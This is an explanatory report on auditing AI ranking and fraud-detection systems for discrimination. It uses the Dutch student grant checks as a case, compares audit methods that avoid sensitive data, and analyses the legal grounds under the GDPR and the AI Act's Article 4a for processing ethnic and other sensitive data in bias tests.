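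### Searching for badly treated groups without knowing who they are

Holstege and colleagues also wanted to know whether an auditor could have found the problem without any data on origin. They used a form of clustering, which sorts people into groups with similar characteristics. Their method starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which results vary most. The result here is whether a student was classed as high-risk. The method stops when further splits would make the clusters too small.

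They applied this to 214,599 students from 2014, leaving out 34,050 whose risk category was unknown, for example because the distance to their parents was unknown. Such a search often finds differences that are due to chance, so they built the clusters on 80% of the data, tested them on the other 20%, and required stronger evidence because they were testing several clusters at once. They found three clusters, and the differences in the share of high-risk students were statistically significant at the 0.1% level.

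| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical members | University students, mostly far from their parents | Students in higher professional education | Vocational students, closer to their parents |
| Classed as high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Non-European migration background (estimate) | 10% | 17% | 41% |

The method did not use the last row. The researchers calculated it afterwards from Statistics Netherlands totals to check whether the worst-treated cluster matched the group that had suffered discrimination. They also ran the test on 50,233 students from 2019 and again found a pattern that matched the earlier findings.

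The match is encouraging but less impressive than it looks, because the method grouped students by the same three characteristics that DUO had used to score them. It was therefore very likely to find clusters with different scores, and anyone who read the formula could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would score highest. Neither the formula nor the clustering showed how many of those students had a migration background. Finding that out required data on origin, even if only as totals.

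The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how well the clusters could stand in for real data. About 41% of the students in cluster 3 had a non-European background, and the cluster contained about 35% of all students with that background. An auditor who used cluster 3 as a proxy for that background would have been wrong about most of the cluster's members and missed most of the students who had it.

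Clustering is more useful when nobody can read the formula, as with the employer's software. It might reveal that a group nobody had thought to check, such as applicants with foreign diplomas and short employment contracts, almost never reaches the top 500. A person then has to judge whether the group is likely to share a protected attribute and whether the employer can justify the result. Holstege and colleagues present their tool as a starting point for experts, not proof of discrimination.

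The method can also miss bias altogether. If the software treats minority applicants worse in every occupation and district, those applicants may be spread thinly across all the clusters, and no cluster will stand out.

### What the discrimination cost the Dutch state

The Dutch government accepted in March 2024 that the checks had indirectly discriminated, and apologised. Later that year a court in Overijssel held in one case that DUO had obtained its evidence of fraud unlawfully and could not use it. The government then set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students, according to LINDA.nl's *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*. In November 2024 it decided to reverse every fine and repayment order from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. DUO began the reversals and refunds in September 2025, and the education ministry expects them to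 be finished in 2028.

Compensation for the harm itself came on top. In Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter to parliament of 2 April 2026, the education minister accepted that the state was liable because its decisions had breached the ban on discrimination and the GDPR. The home visits had also violated students' right to privacy. The letter divides the students into three groups:

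- About 12,000 had a home visit but no penalty. DUO will offer them €500 each.
- About 10,000 had a home visit and a penalty. They can accept €2,000 plus interest or ask for an individual assessment, which may produce a higher or lower sum.
- Up to 4,000 had a visit during trials between 2009 and 2012. DUO has no accurate list of them, so they have to come forward themselves.

The ministry expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. Some of the money will go to students who actually lived with their parents, because the ministry treats all the evidence from these checks as unlawfully obtained.

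Since June 2023, DUO has chosen students for checks at random, but it has not given up on risk scores. According to Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026), the ministry's June progress report, DUO was setting up a secure environment to analyse past checks and design a new selection model that would be effective without discriminating, but it still lacked enough clean, reliable data to validate one. That month, a state commission on discrimination and racism urged the government to stop all data-driven profiling in public services and named DUO as an example, according to Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026).

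DUO might have prevented most of this by requesting a table of group totals in 2012, which would not have required asking students about their origin.

### Matched fictitious applications

The employer can also test its software with fictitious applicants. The vendor writes pairs of applications that are identical except for one sign of a protected attribute, such as a typically Turkish name in one and a typically Dutch name in the other, and runs both through the software. If the scores differ consistently, that sign is the cause, because nothing else changed. Researchers have long tested human recruiters this way by answering real job adverts. Testing software is easier, since the vendor can run thousands of pairs on a copy of it without anyone having to read them.

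The test involves no sensitive data as long as the applicants are fictitious. If the vendor only changes the name on a real applicant's CV, the rest of the CV may still identify that person.

A name can signal social class or age as well as origin, so the vendor should use many different names and also vary other signs, such as languages, clubs and places of study. Even then, the test shows only whether the software reacts to the signs themselves.

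Matched applications miss the effect of the ten-point deduction for long journeys to work, because two fictitious applicants with the same address get the same deduction. The deduction affected 40% of minority applicants and 15% of everyone else, so it lowered their average scores by 4 and 1.5 points respectively. Matched applications are good at finding software that penalises a name, but poor at finding neutral rules that hurt one group more because its members live, study or work in different places. Many indirect discrimination claims concern such rules.

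### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. A program learns the patterns in a real dataset, such as how age relates to experience, and generates records of invented people that follow the same patterns. A vendor could then test its software on 100,000 invented applicants and share their records with outside auditors.

The program can reproduce only patterns in the original records. If those records don't include ethnic origin, it cannot reproduce how origin relates to postcodes, schools or gaps in employment. Someone could add origin to the invented records at random, but then minority applicants would have about the same journeys to work as everyone else, and the ten-point deduction would appear to affect both groups equally. If the vendor instead assumed that 40% of minority applicants had long journeys, the test would show a difference between the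 groups, but only because of that assumption.

Van Bekkum concludes that a vendor needs a smaller, representative sample of real sensitive data to create useful synthetic data, and may need the AI Act's exception to process that sample. Synthetic data can reduce how many people handle the real records and for how long, but it seldom removes the need for those records. A small sample is also a problem, because a program trained on data from only 20 Roma applicants will learn little about how Roma applicants in general differ from one another.

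Synthetic data are not automatically anonymous either, although the AI Act's phrase "synthetic or anonymised data" might suggest that the two have the same status. The EDPB's draft points out that someone may be able to learn something about a real person by querying synthetic data or the model that produced them. If what they learn is specific and meaningful, the data fail the inference test. One obvious risk would be that the program copies an unusual applicant's data almost exactly.

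A vendor can still use synthetic data that are not based on a real sample to check that its testing code works, or to see whether its method detects a known bias planted in the records. Neither check measures bias against the employer's actual applicants.

### Guessing ethnic origin from names and addresses

Another option is to estimate each applicant's ethnic origin. Researchers in the United States do this by combining data on the ethnic make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and of the applicant's neighbourhood. Suppose 60% of people with the surname belong to a minority. The minority makes up 20% of the city but 40% of the applicant's district, so its members are twice as likely to live there as city residents in general. Everyone else is 0.75 times as likely. Multiplying these figures by the surname shares gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for the minority and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 for everyone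 else. The estimated probability that the applicant belongs to the minority is therefore 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.3) = 80%.

This calculation assumes that a surname gives the same information about ethnicity in every district. It also works badly for people who took a spouse's name, adopted people, and groups whose surnames are common in the majority population.

Even a fairly good guess can distort the result. In this invented example, 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants belong to a minority. They get interviews at a rate of 10%, against 20% for everyone else. The guess correctly labels 70% of the minority but also mislabels 10% of the others:

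| | Really in the minority | Really not | Interviews | Interview rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as minority | 1,400 | 800 | 300 | 13.6% |
| Labelled as other | 600 | 7,200 | 1,500 | 19.2% |

The measured gap is 5.6 percentage points, when the true gap is 10. Mixing the groups has hidden almost half of it.

Guessing origin from names can also overstate the gap. Suppose the software penalises the names themselves, so that 10% of applicants with minority-sounding names get interviews, compared with 20% of all other applicants, whatever their real origin. The estimated gap is then ten points. But the 600 minority applicants with majority-sounding names avoid the penalty, and 800 applicants from outside the minority are penalised because their names sound like minority names. The true interview rates are therefore 13% for minority applicants and 19% for everyone else, a gap of six points.

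In the first example, an auditor who knows how often the guesses are wrong can correct for the errors. Measuring that error rate requires a sample of people whose real origin is known, an objection van Bekkum also makes to automated methods of generating stand-in labels. The auditor would also need to know whether the errors are related to the software's scores, as they are in the second example.

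A table of surnames and their typical origins can be anonymous, because it describes the population at large. But once the employer uses the table to guess a named applicant's origin, the guess is almost certainly sensitive data, so it does not count as "other data". The employer would need the same exception as for asking applicants directly, and would get less accurate data.

### Encrypted computation

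Cryptography allows two organisations to calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Suppose applicants answer a voluntary question about ethnic origin, with 1 for belonging to a minority and 0 for not. Each applicant's device splits the answer into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each of two separate bodies, so neither body can work out the answer from its number alone. An answer of 1 might become 734 and 267, which add up to 1,001. Both bodies have agreed to ignore whole thousands, which leaves 1.

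The employer then tells both bodies which applicants got an interview. Each body adds up its own numbers for those applicants, and the sum of the two totals is the number of minority applicants interviewed. (A real system would use much larger numbers.) The count is exact, and nobody sees any applicant's origin unless the two bodies secretly pool their data.

Encrypted computation gives strong protection against leaks and curious managers, but applicants must still provide real information about their ethnic origin, and the method can't correct for those who decline to answer. Under the EDPB's draft, encryption can support anonymisation but is not the same thing, because it is designed to be reversible. A person also counts as identifiable under the draft if several organisations hold the information needed to identify them and are reasonably likely to combine it. The employer should therefore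 treat encrypted computation as a safeguard for sensitive data and should not assume that it removes the need for an exception.

### Deciding whether other data will do

The employer should start by writing down exactly what it wants to find out:

| What the employer wants to know | Can it find out without holding sensitive data? |
|---|---|
| Does the software react to a name, a club or another sign of origin? | Yes, with matched fictitious applications |
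| Do any kinds of applicants do unusually badly? | Often, with clustering, but not whether they share a protected attribute |
| Do applicants from districts with large minorities do worse? | Yes, with area statistics, but only for the districts |
| Do minority applicants get fewer interviews, and by how much? | Only if a statistics office or similar body can supply totals |
| Do applicants of a particular religion or sexual orientation get fewer interviews? | Usually not, because few public registers record these attributes |
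| Did a change to the software reduce the gap for real minority applicants? | Only with new totals after the change |

An employer can usually test how the software responds to a particular input without using sensitive data. Other data are not enough if the answer depends on which real applicants belong to a group and nobody can supply reliable totals. In that case, the employer can record why each alternative fails and look for a legal way to use sensitive data.

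The employer should still start with the tests that don't require sensitive data. If matched applications show that the software gives lower scores to applicants with Turkish names, the vendor can fix that immediately without asking anyone about their origin. But if the test finds nothing, the employer has ruled out only one cause of bias, and its minority applicants may still rank lowest for other reasons.

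## Finding a legal ground for sensitive data in the GDPR

An employer that needs to know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority has to satisfy two articles of the GDPR. Article 6 requires one of six legal grounds for processing any personal data. Article 9 forbids processing sensitive data unless one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2) also applies. Data on sex and age need only a ground under Article 6.

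The Court of Justice confirmed in ZQ (C-667/21, 2023) that processing sensitive data under an Article 9 exception also requires a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR. A German medical service had assessed the fitness for work of one of its own employees at the request of his health insurer. Even if the exception for assessing employees' working capacity covered his health data, the service also needed an Article 6 ground. Article 4a of the AI Act likewise supplies only an exception to Article 9, so anyone relying on it still needs a ground under Article 6. Van Bekkum wrote of the earlier version that meeting all the AI Act's conditions is not enough for a vendor.

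### Choosing a ground under Article 6

Three of the six grounds in Article 6 rarely suit bias testing. Applicants may not feel free to refuse consent, which is as much a problem here as under Article 9. The contract ground covers only what is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, or for steps that person asked for beforehand. Bias testing rarely qualifies, because an employer can consider an application without testing its software for bias. The ground for protecting someone's vital interests is meant for emergencies. That leaves legal obligation, public task and legitimate interests.

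The choice of legal ground affects whether applicants can object. They can object to processing based on a public task or legitimate interests, but not to processing based on a legal obligation. The employer also has to name its ground when it tells applicants how it will use their data.

Van Bekkum considers **legal obligation** the most plausible ground for providers of high-risk systems, because Article 10 of the AI Act specifically requires them to examine their data for bias. Banks rely on the same ground when the law requires them to look for fraud.

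This ground covers only duties the controller already has, and the vendor's duty does not start until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are safety components of regulated products. Testing earlier to be ready in time is sensible engineering, and a vendor could argue that the duty requires it, but a duty that has not yet begun is a weak legal basis when legitimate interests are available. Many systems sold before the deadline are also exempt from the duty.

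Even after the deadline, the duty concerns the data sets used to develop the system. Van Bekkum reads it as excluding bias that arises only when a customer uses the software in a different setting. A vendor studying an employer's live rankings would therefore need another legal ground.

The employer has no such duty. Article 4a(2) extends the AI Act's exception to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk, but expressly creates no duty to test. Equality law does not require such tests either.

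More specific laws can create a legal obligation. For example, the Pay Transparency Directive requires employers with at least 100 workers to report the pay gap between women and men, which they cannot do without data on sex. Under the Platform Work Directive, a delivery platform must evaluate its automated decisions once national law implements that duty.

The **public task** ground covers work in the public interest or under official authority, and it needs a basis in EU or national law. An agency that pays student grants can argue that checking its fraud controls for discrimination is part of administering grants lawfully. Van Bekkum doubts that private companies can use the ground, because they also pursue private interests. A software company does not have a public task just because preventing discrimination benefits the public.

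**Legitimate interests** is the most practical ground for a private employer, and for a vendor whose legal duty has not begun. Public authorities cannot use it when performing their tasks.

The Court explained the legitimate interest test in KNLTB (C-621/22, 2024). The Dutch tennis association had sold its members' details to two sponsors, a sports shop and a lottery operator, for marketing. The Court held that even a commercial interest could be legitimate if it was lawful, rejecting the Dutch data protection authority's argument that a law had to recognise the interest. The association also had to show that the processing was strictly necessary and that its members' interests did not outweigh its own. The Court noted that the association could have asked its members first, and it doubted that they expected their club to pass their details to a lottery operator.

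The employer has a much better case if it wants to compare men's and women's interview rates. Van Bekkum reads KNLTB as supporting the protection of fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, as a legitimate interest. The employer cannot measure any gap between the rates without knowing applicants' sex, and the comparison has no direct consequences for any individual. The employer should tell applicants about the comparison on the form, so that they can expect it, and give the analyst a copy of the data without names. If it already holds the data for another reason, the GDPR presumes that reuse for statistics is compatible with the original purpose, provided there are suitable safeguards.

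Van Bekkum raises two concerns about this ground. A vendor may struggle to inform people whose data it received from someone else, and if many people object, the remaining data may no longer be representative. The first concern matters less for the employer, which has every applicant's contact details. The second still applies but is limited, because people who object must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the employer may continue using their data if it has compelling grounds.

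The European Commission has proposed GDPR amendments with a draft preamble that would help here. It gives detecting and removing bias as an example of an interest that may benefit people and society. The draft appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a marked-up negotiating text from June. The wording is not law, and the final text may omit it.

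| Who tests what | Most plausible Article 6 ground |
|---|---|
| Vendor: development data, before 2 December 2027 | Legitimate interests |
| Vendor: development data, after that date | Legal obligation, unless the system is exempt |
| Private employer: its own ranking | Legitimate interests |
| Public agency: its own decisions | Public task |
| Larger employer: pay gap between women and men | Legal obligation |

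The employer needs no further legal ground for data on sex and age, but it still needs an exception under Article 9(2) for data on the other four protected attributes.

### Asking for explicit consent

Explicit consent requires a clear statement, such as a signed form or a box that the applicant ticks beside a specific request. The applicant must also know what the data are for. The hardest condition to meet in recruitment is that the applicant must be able to refuse or withdraw consent without being disadvantaged.

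In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considered it unlikely that current or future employees can consent freely, because of the imbalance of power between them and the employer. It did not rule out consent where refusing has no adverse consequences. Consent is most likely to be valid if an outside body runs a separate survey and the recruiters never learn who answered. A regulator might still reject it, so it is risky to rely on consent for a permanent testing programme.

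Voluntary answers can also give the wrong result. In the earlier example, 10% of 2,000 minority applicants and 20% of 8,000 majority applicants got interviews. Suppose the survey goes out after the invitations, and half of the interviewed applicants reply, but only a fifth of the rejected majority applicants and a tenth of the rejected minority applicants do. Among those who reply, the interview rates are 35.7% for minority applicants and 38.5% for majority applicants. The measured gap is less than three percentage points instead of ten, because rejected minority applicants, who have the most reason to distrust the employer, were the least likely to answer.

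Consent works better for a vendor that has no power over the people it asks. It could pay volunteers to provide a CV and state their ethnic origin, then run the CVs through its software. Anyone who refused would lose only the fee. The vendor can find bias in the software this way, but it cannot measure the gap between ethnic groups among an employer's own applicants, who may differ from the volunteers.

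### Exceptions that depend on another law

**Employment law.** Article 9(2)(b) allows processing that is necessary to meet obligations or exercise specific rights under employment or social security law. An EU or national law, or a collective agreement made under national law, must authorise the processing and provide safeguards. In Germany, for example, employers with at least 20 jobs must generally fill 5% of them with severely disabled people or pay a levy, so they need to know which employees count towards the quota.

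That does not entitle a German employer to ask all its applicants about disability to test a ranking. A ban on discrimination alone is also unlikely to be enough, since it does not authorise any data collection. A collective agreement might authorise it if national law lets unions and employers agree on equality monitoring, but the agreement would have to serve an existing right or obligation in employment law.

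**Substantial public interest.** Article 9(2)(g) is the most natural exception for bias testing, but it requires an EU or national law that is proportionate to its aim, respects the essence of the right to data protection, and contains specific safeguards. An employer cannot meet this requirement by declaring that its own test is in the public interest. Van Bekkum explains that the AI Act's exception for bias testing is such a law. Where Article 4a does not apply, a Member State could pass its own law.

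**Research and statistics.** Article 9(2)(j) also requires a basis in EU or national law. In Germany, Section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act provides this basis by allowing the use of sensitive data without consent when necessary for research or statistics, if the controller's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. A university studying how recruitment software treats minorities could plausibly rely on it.

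It is less clear whether a vendor could rely on the exception for research and statistics to run a routine test before each release. The GDPR's preamble counts privately funded research and technological development as research, which helps the vendor. It also describes statistical results as aggregates that are not used for decisions about a particular person, which fits a comparison of interview rates. But if every internal check counted as research or statistics, the exception would cover much of ordinary business, so a regulator would probably resist that reading.

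The remaining exceptions offer little help:

- **Legal claims.** If a rejected applicant sues for ethnic discrimination, the employer may use the sensitive data it needs to defend itself. This is unlikely to permit it to collect everyone's ethnic origin in case somebody sues.
- **Data that people have clearly made public.** An applicant may have written publicly about being gay, but the few who do so are not a representative sample.
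- **Vital interests, non-profit bodies' members, healthcare and public health.** These exceptions serve other purposes and do not fit an employer's bias test.

### What national laws add

Because several exceptions depend on national law, the same test may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. Member States may also add conditions for health, genetic and biometric data, which can affect tests on disability. Van Bekkum found that no national law in Europe permitted the use of sensitive data to remove bias from AI, though national laws may still address equality monitoring.

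Article 25 of the Dutch law implementing the GDPR allows organisations to process data on ethnic origin to give members of a disadvantaged minority preferential treatment. The data must concern something objective, such as the country where the person, their parents or their grandparents were born, and the person must not have objected in writing. A Dutch employer could use this provision for a lawful programme to recruit more people from a minority. Using it to test whether software ranks them fairly would stretch the provision.

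French law is more restrictive. In 2007 the Constitutional Council struck down a provision on ethnic statistics and held that studies of diversity could use objective data but could not be based on ethnic origin or race. A French employer might therefore ask about parents' country of birth, a less direct measure. It is unsettled how that ruling fits with Article 4a, which applies directly in France.

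The United Kingdom's Data Protection Act, passed in 2018 while the country was still an EU member, is an example of what a broader law could look like. It allows organisations to use data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment. They may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person, and they must stop using a person's data if that person asks them to in writing. Such a law would fit the employer's test almost exactly, whether software or recruiters had ranked the applicants.

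### Whether the GDPR needed a new exception

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked in 2023 whether the EU should create an exception for using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by AI. One argument for it is that, under the existing exceptions, an organisation may be responsible for discrimination that it has no lawful way to measure.

In September 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that Breeze, a Dutch dating app, could and should change its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Van Bekkum notes that the developer still had no exception that allowed it to use the sensitive data it needed, and that the AI Act's original exception did not help because dating apps are not high-risk. Article 4a(2) may now provide one. But the data would not necessarily have solved Breeze's problem, since the bias could have come from the algorithm or from having few users of some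 ethnic origins. An advertising campaign to attract more of those users might have worked better.

Van Bekkum also suggests that sensitive data could have prevented many past AI scandals. The Dutch student grants case supports this only partly, because totals from the statistics office were enough to reveal the discrimination. The argument is strongest for attributes on which no public body holds reliable records, such as religion and sexual orientation, but people may be particularly reluctant to disclose these.

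Opponents worry first about storage, because a list of people's religions can do far more damage than a biased ranking if someone misuses it. During the German occupation of the Netherlands, population registers that recorded religion helped the authorities find Jewish residents. Collecting less data and deleting it quickly both reduce the danger. Van Bekkum recommends testing a representative sample where possible. In the running example, a random sample of about 500 of the 10,000 applicants would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 10% and 20%, if everyone in the sample answered truthfully. Smaller gaps would require far larger samples.

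They also fear that companies will use audits as a pretext for collecting data. The law can forbid this, but outsiders may find it hard to detect a breach. That is a reason to demand a specific test plan before anyone collects the data.

A third objection is that techniques for preventing discrimination are not yet mature. Van Bekkum, who supports the AI Act's approach, accepts this and also that the Act does not specify which biases a vendor must remove. A vendor may therefore struggle to show that it needs sensitive data for a correction that might not work, although measuring a gap between groups takes only simple arithmetic.

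On balance, the arguments favour a narrow exception for tests that cannot be done with other data, but they do not justify limiting it to AI systems. Article 4a covers only those systems, so an employer that replaced its software with human recruiters could no longer use the exception to check their decisions for bias, though people discriminate too. A provision in the GDPR could have covered both human and AI decisions.

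### The proposed exception for leftover data

A separate proposal would add an exception to the GDPR itself, but to address a different problem. It is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The AI Act changes became law in July 2026, while the GDPR changes are still under discussion.

The Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note* (February 2026) describes the Commission's proposed exception, Article 9(2)(k). It would cover developing and operating AI when the controller does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains in the material anyway. Latvia objected in comments to the Council that a special exception for AI would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike.

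National governments nevertheless agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), their text covers sensitive data only if they remain in training data incidentally, not if a company collects them deliberately. A company that finds such data must delete them. If that is technically impossible, it must keep them out of the system's output and away from third parties.

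Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany's reported objections concerned matters such as trade secrets and cookies, so its vote is weak evidence of whether it supports the new exception.

The same position would also write into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that this would let AI companies' profits override people's rights almost automatically. Cornelißen reads the change as still requiring companies to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The June draft supports that reading, since it keeps the other conditions of the legitimate interests ground. Either way, the change concerns Article 6 and would not by itself permit anyone to process ethnic data.

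Another change could affect outside auditors. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data but add rules on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. Cornelißen explains that under those rules, coded data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify anyone. The digital rights network EDRi had criticised an earlier draft in its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) because the same data set could be personal data for one organisation and not for another. With or without this change, the employer would still need an exception to collect the sensitive data.

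The European Parliament has not agreed its position and expects to do so in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can begin. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and related privacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). In early October, the camps in Parliament were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). On 19 November, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a coalition of organisations was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification.

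The employer has no reason to wait for the outcome, because the proposed exception would not cover its test. Suppose the vendor trains its software on 500,000 old CVs and filters out obvious references to health, religion and union membership, but misses a few thousand. The software would work just as well without these leftover data. Under the exception, the vendor would not break the law merely because its filter was imperfect.

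A bias test, by contrast, requires the vendor to know each person's ethnic origin, link it to that person's score, and keep it until the comparison is finished. The preamble in the Council's June draft expressly excludes sensitive data that are necessary for the purpose of the processing. It refers anyone who needs such data for bias testing to the existing exceptions in Article 9(2) or to the AI Act.

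The vendor also could not use the sensitive data remaining in its old CVs as a test set. If it searched those CVs for people who mentioned a mosque and compared their scores with everyone else's, it would be deliberately using data that the proposed exception would require it to delete. The comparison would also be unreliable, because most Muslim applicants do not mention a mosque on their CVs. The June draft also excludes sensitive data that people provide to an AI system during its use, so the exception would not cover sensitive details in the CVs that the employer's own applicants submit for ranking.

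## Using the AI Act's exception for bias testing

An employer that cannot rely on consent or national law will usually have to use Article 4a of the AI Act. Since July 2026, the article has allowed nearly anyone who develops or uses an AI system to process sensitive data for bias testing, under strict conditions. The employer still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, normally legitimate interests.

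Article 4a doesn't oblige applicants to disclose anything, and they can leave a question about ethnic origin blank. But if they answer, the employer no longer has to prove that they consented freely, because a law now permits the processing.

### From high-risk providers to almost everyone

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where strictly necessary for monitoring, detecting and correcting bias. Article 10(5) of the version adopted in 2024 dropped the word "monitoring" and added six conditions. Van Bekkum thinks legislators dropped the word deliberately because they did not want providers to process sensitive data continuously throughout a system's life.

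Article 10(5) covered only providers, so an employer that had bought its software could not rely on it. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing it with an exception for providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. It also proposed lowering the standard to "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else.

The EDPB responded jointly with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the wider scope in principle. The two bodies accepted that no list of high-risk systems can be complete, and that uncorrected bias may put more people at risk than testing for it does. But they wanted strict necessity to apply to everyone.

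Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026, and the final law requires strict necessity throughout. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also keeps the six conditions from the 2024 Act almost word for word.

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union give their reasons in recital 9 of the amending regulation. They describe bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest, which is what Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR requires. They add that deployers can cause bias too, and that systems outside the high-risk list can do serious harm, such as a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences and in effect shuts certain groups out of public services.

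According to Recital 9, providers may use the exception to prepare for the high-risk requirements. The vendor of the ranking software can therefore start testing now, about a year before its duties begin in December 2027.

### Who may use it and for what

Article 4a(1) covers providers of high-risk systems. It is tied to their duties to examine development data for bias (Article 10(2)(f)) and to act on what they find (Article 10(2)(g)). These duties concern biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law.

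Point (f) singles out cases where a system's output influences its future input. This could easily happen with the ranking software. If recruiters interview only people near the top of the ranking and the vendor retrains the software on the recruiters' choices, applicants ranked low have no chance to show that their ranking was wrong.

Paragraph 2 covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They may look for biases with the same kinds of harmful effects, but they do not have to.

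| Organisation | Paragraph | What it may test |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the ranking software | 1 | The data sets it uses to develop the software |
| Employer that uses the software | 2 | Its rankings of real applicants |
| Employer that builds and uses its own ranking tool | 1 and 2 | Both |
| Developer of a general-purpose language model inside the software | 2 | The model |
| Dating app that is not high-risk | 2 | The app's recommendations |
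| Outside auditor or university | Neither | Nothing in its own right |
| Employer whose recruiters work without AI | Neither | Nothing |

If van Bekkum is right that Article 10 concerns only development data, paragraph 1 does not let a recruitment software vendor study bias in its customers' live rankings. Paragraph 2 does not help, because it excludes providers of high-risk systems. A dating app may therefore have more freedom to study its live results than the vendor does, even though mistakes in recruitment software can deprive people of jobs. The vendor could argue that past rankings become testing data once it uses them to develop the next version, but it is safer for the employer to test live results itself.

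Under Article 25, an employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system changes from a deployer to a provider. Van Bekkum finds it unclear whether retraining a system on a company's own data counts as a substantial modification. If it does, the employer must examine that data for bias and can use the exception in paragraph 1.

### What "strictly necessary" demands

Processing is strictly necessary only if no less intrusive means would achieve the stated purpose. Van Bekkum uses two Court of Justice rulings to explain how demanding this requirement is. Both rulings concerned EU legislation rather than a company's testing, but he considers them relevant because the exception implements the same right to data protection.

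In Schecke (C-92/09 and C-93/09, 2010), a farming business and a farmer in Germany challenged EU rules that required every farm subsidy recipient's name and payments to be published online. The Court accepted that taxpayers had an interest in knowing where the money went, but it struck the rules down for individuals because the EU institutions had not considered less intrusive options, such as naming only those who received large or frequent payments. By the same reasoning, the employer should consider less intrusive tests before it collects any data, and keep proof that it did.

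Digital Rights Ireland (C-293/12 and C-594/12, 2014) concerned a directive that made telecoms companies store data on everyone's calls and messages for between six months and two years, to help fight serious crime. The Court declared the directive invalid because it covered people with no connection to crime, set no objective limits on the authorities' access, and did not tie the storage period to how useful the data were. An employer planning a bias test must likewise decide whose data it needs, who may see them, and how long to keep them.

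Statistics can help answer the first of these. A random sample of about 500 applicants would probably reveal the ten-point gap in the running example, while an equal chance of finding a five-point gap requires a sample of about 2,600. An employer that looked only for a ten-point gap but recorded the ethnic origin of all 10,000 applicants would collect 20 times as much data as it needed.

Strict necessity can also justify collecting more data. If 2% of applicants are Roma, a sample of 500 will include only about ten, too few to assess reliably how the software treats Roma people. An employer with a specific reason to suspect bias against them may have to ask all applicants about their ethnicity.

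### Meeting the six conditions

The employer or vendor must meet all six conditions, as well as the GDPR's ordinary rules. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) turn the conditions into practical questions for recruitment software. The paper, by researchers in Pisa and staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, refers to the old Article 10(5), but its questions fit Article 4a equally well.

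Condition (a) requires the employer to show that other data would not be adequate for the test. The employer should have a dated note that identifies the suspected bias, gives the results of any tests without sensitive data, and explains why the remaining alternatives would miss the bias. The employer must write this note before collecting the sensitive data. A general statement that synthetic data are unreliable is not enough, because it is not specific to the test.

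Condition (b) requires technical limits on reuse, so a written policy against reuse is not enough. It also requires state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation. The employer could keep the answers on a separate encrypted server that the ranking software cannot reach, with codes in place of names. The codes protect little if they are the same application numbers that recruiters see every day. Punzi and colleagues ask whether pseudonymisation works in a small pool of applicants, where age and occupation may be enough to identify someone. Because the condition refers to the state of the art, the employer should consider encrypted computation and record its reasons if it decides not to use it.

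To satisfy condition (c), the employer must control and document access to the data, and bind everyone who has access to confidentiality. It should be able to produce a list of these people, their signed undertakings and a log of every time they opened the data. Common weak points are system administrators, who can often open every file by default, and HR managers who join the analysis and then sit in on interviews.

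Condition (d) forbids transmitting the data to other parties or giving them access. Evidence of compliance might include blocked exports, network settings and a diagram of where the data go. An employer can breach this condition by using an ordinary online survey tool that stores applicants' answers on another company's servers, or by sending a spreadsheet of the data to the vendor's help desk.

Under condition (e), the employer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It needs a fixed deletion date, because "as long as necessary" is not a retention period. It also needs a person responsible and a log that proves all copies were deleted, including backups and files on analysts' laptops, which are easy to forget.

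Finally, condition (f) requires the organisation's GDPR records to explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data could not achieve the same result. An entry that only repeats the wording of the law does not meet this condition, because a regulator cannot verify it. Punzi and colleagues suggest recording a technical or statistical analysis, such as the sample-size calculation above.

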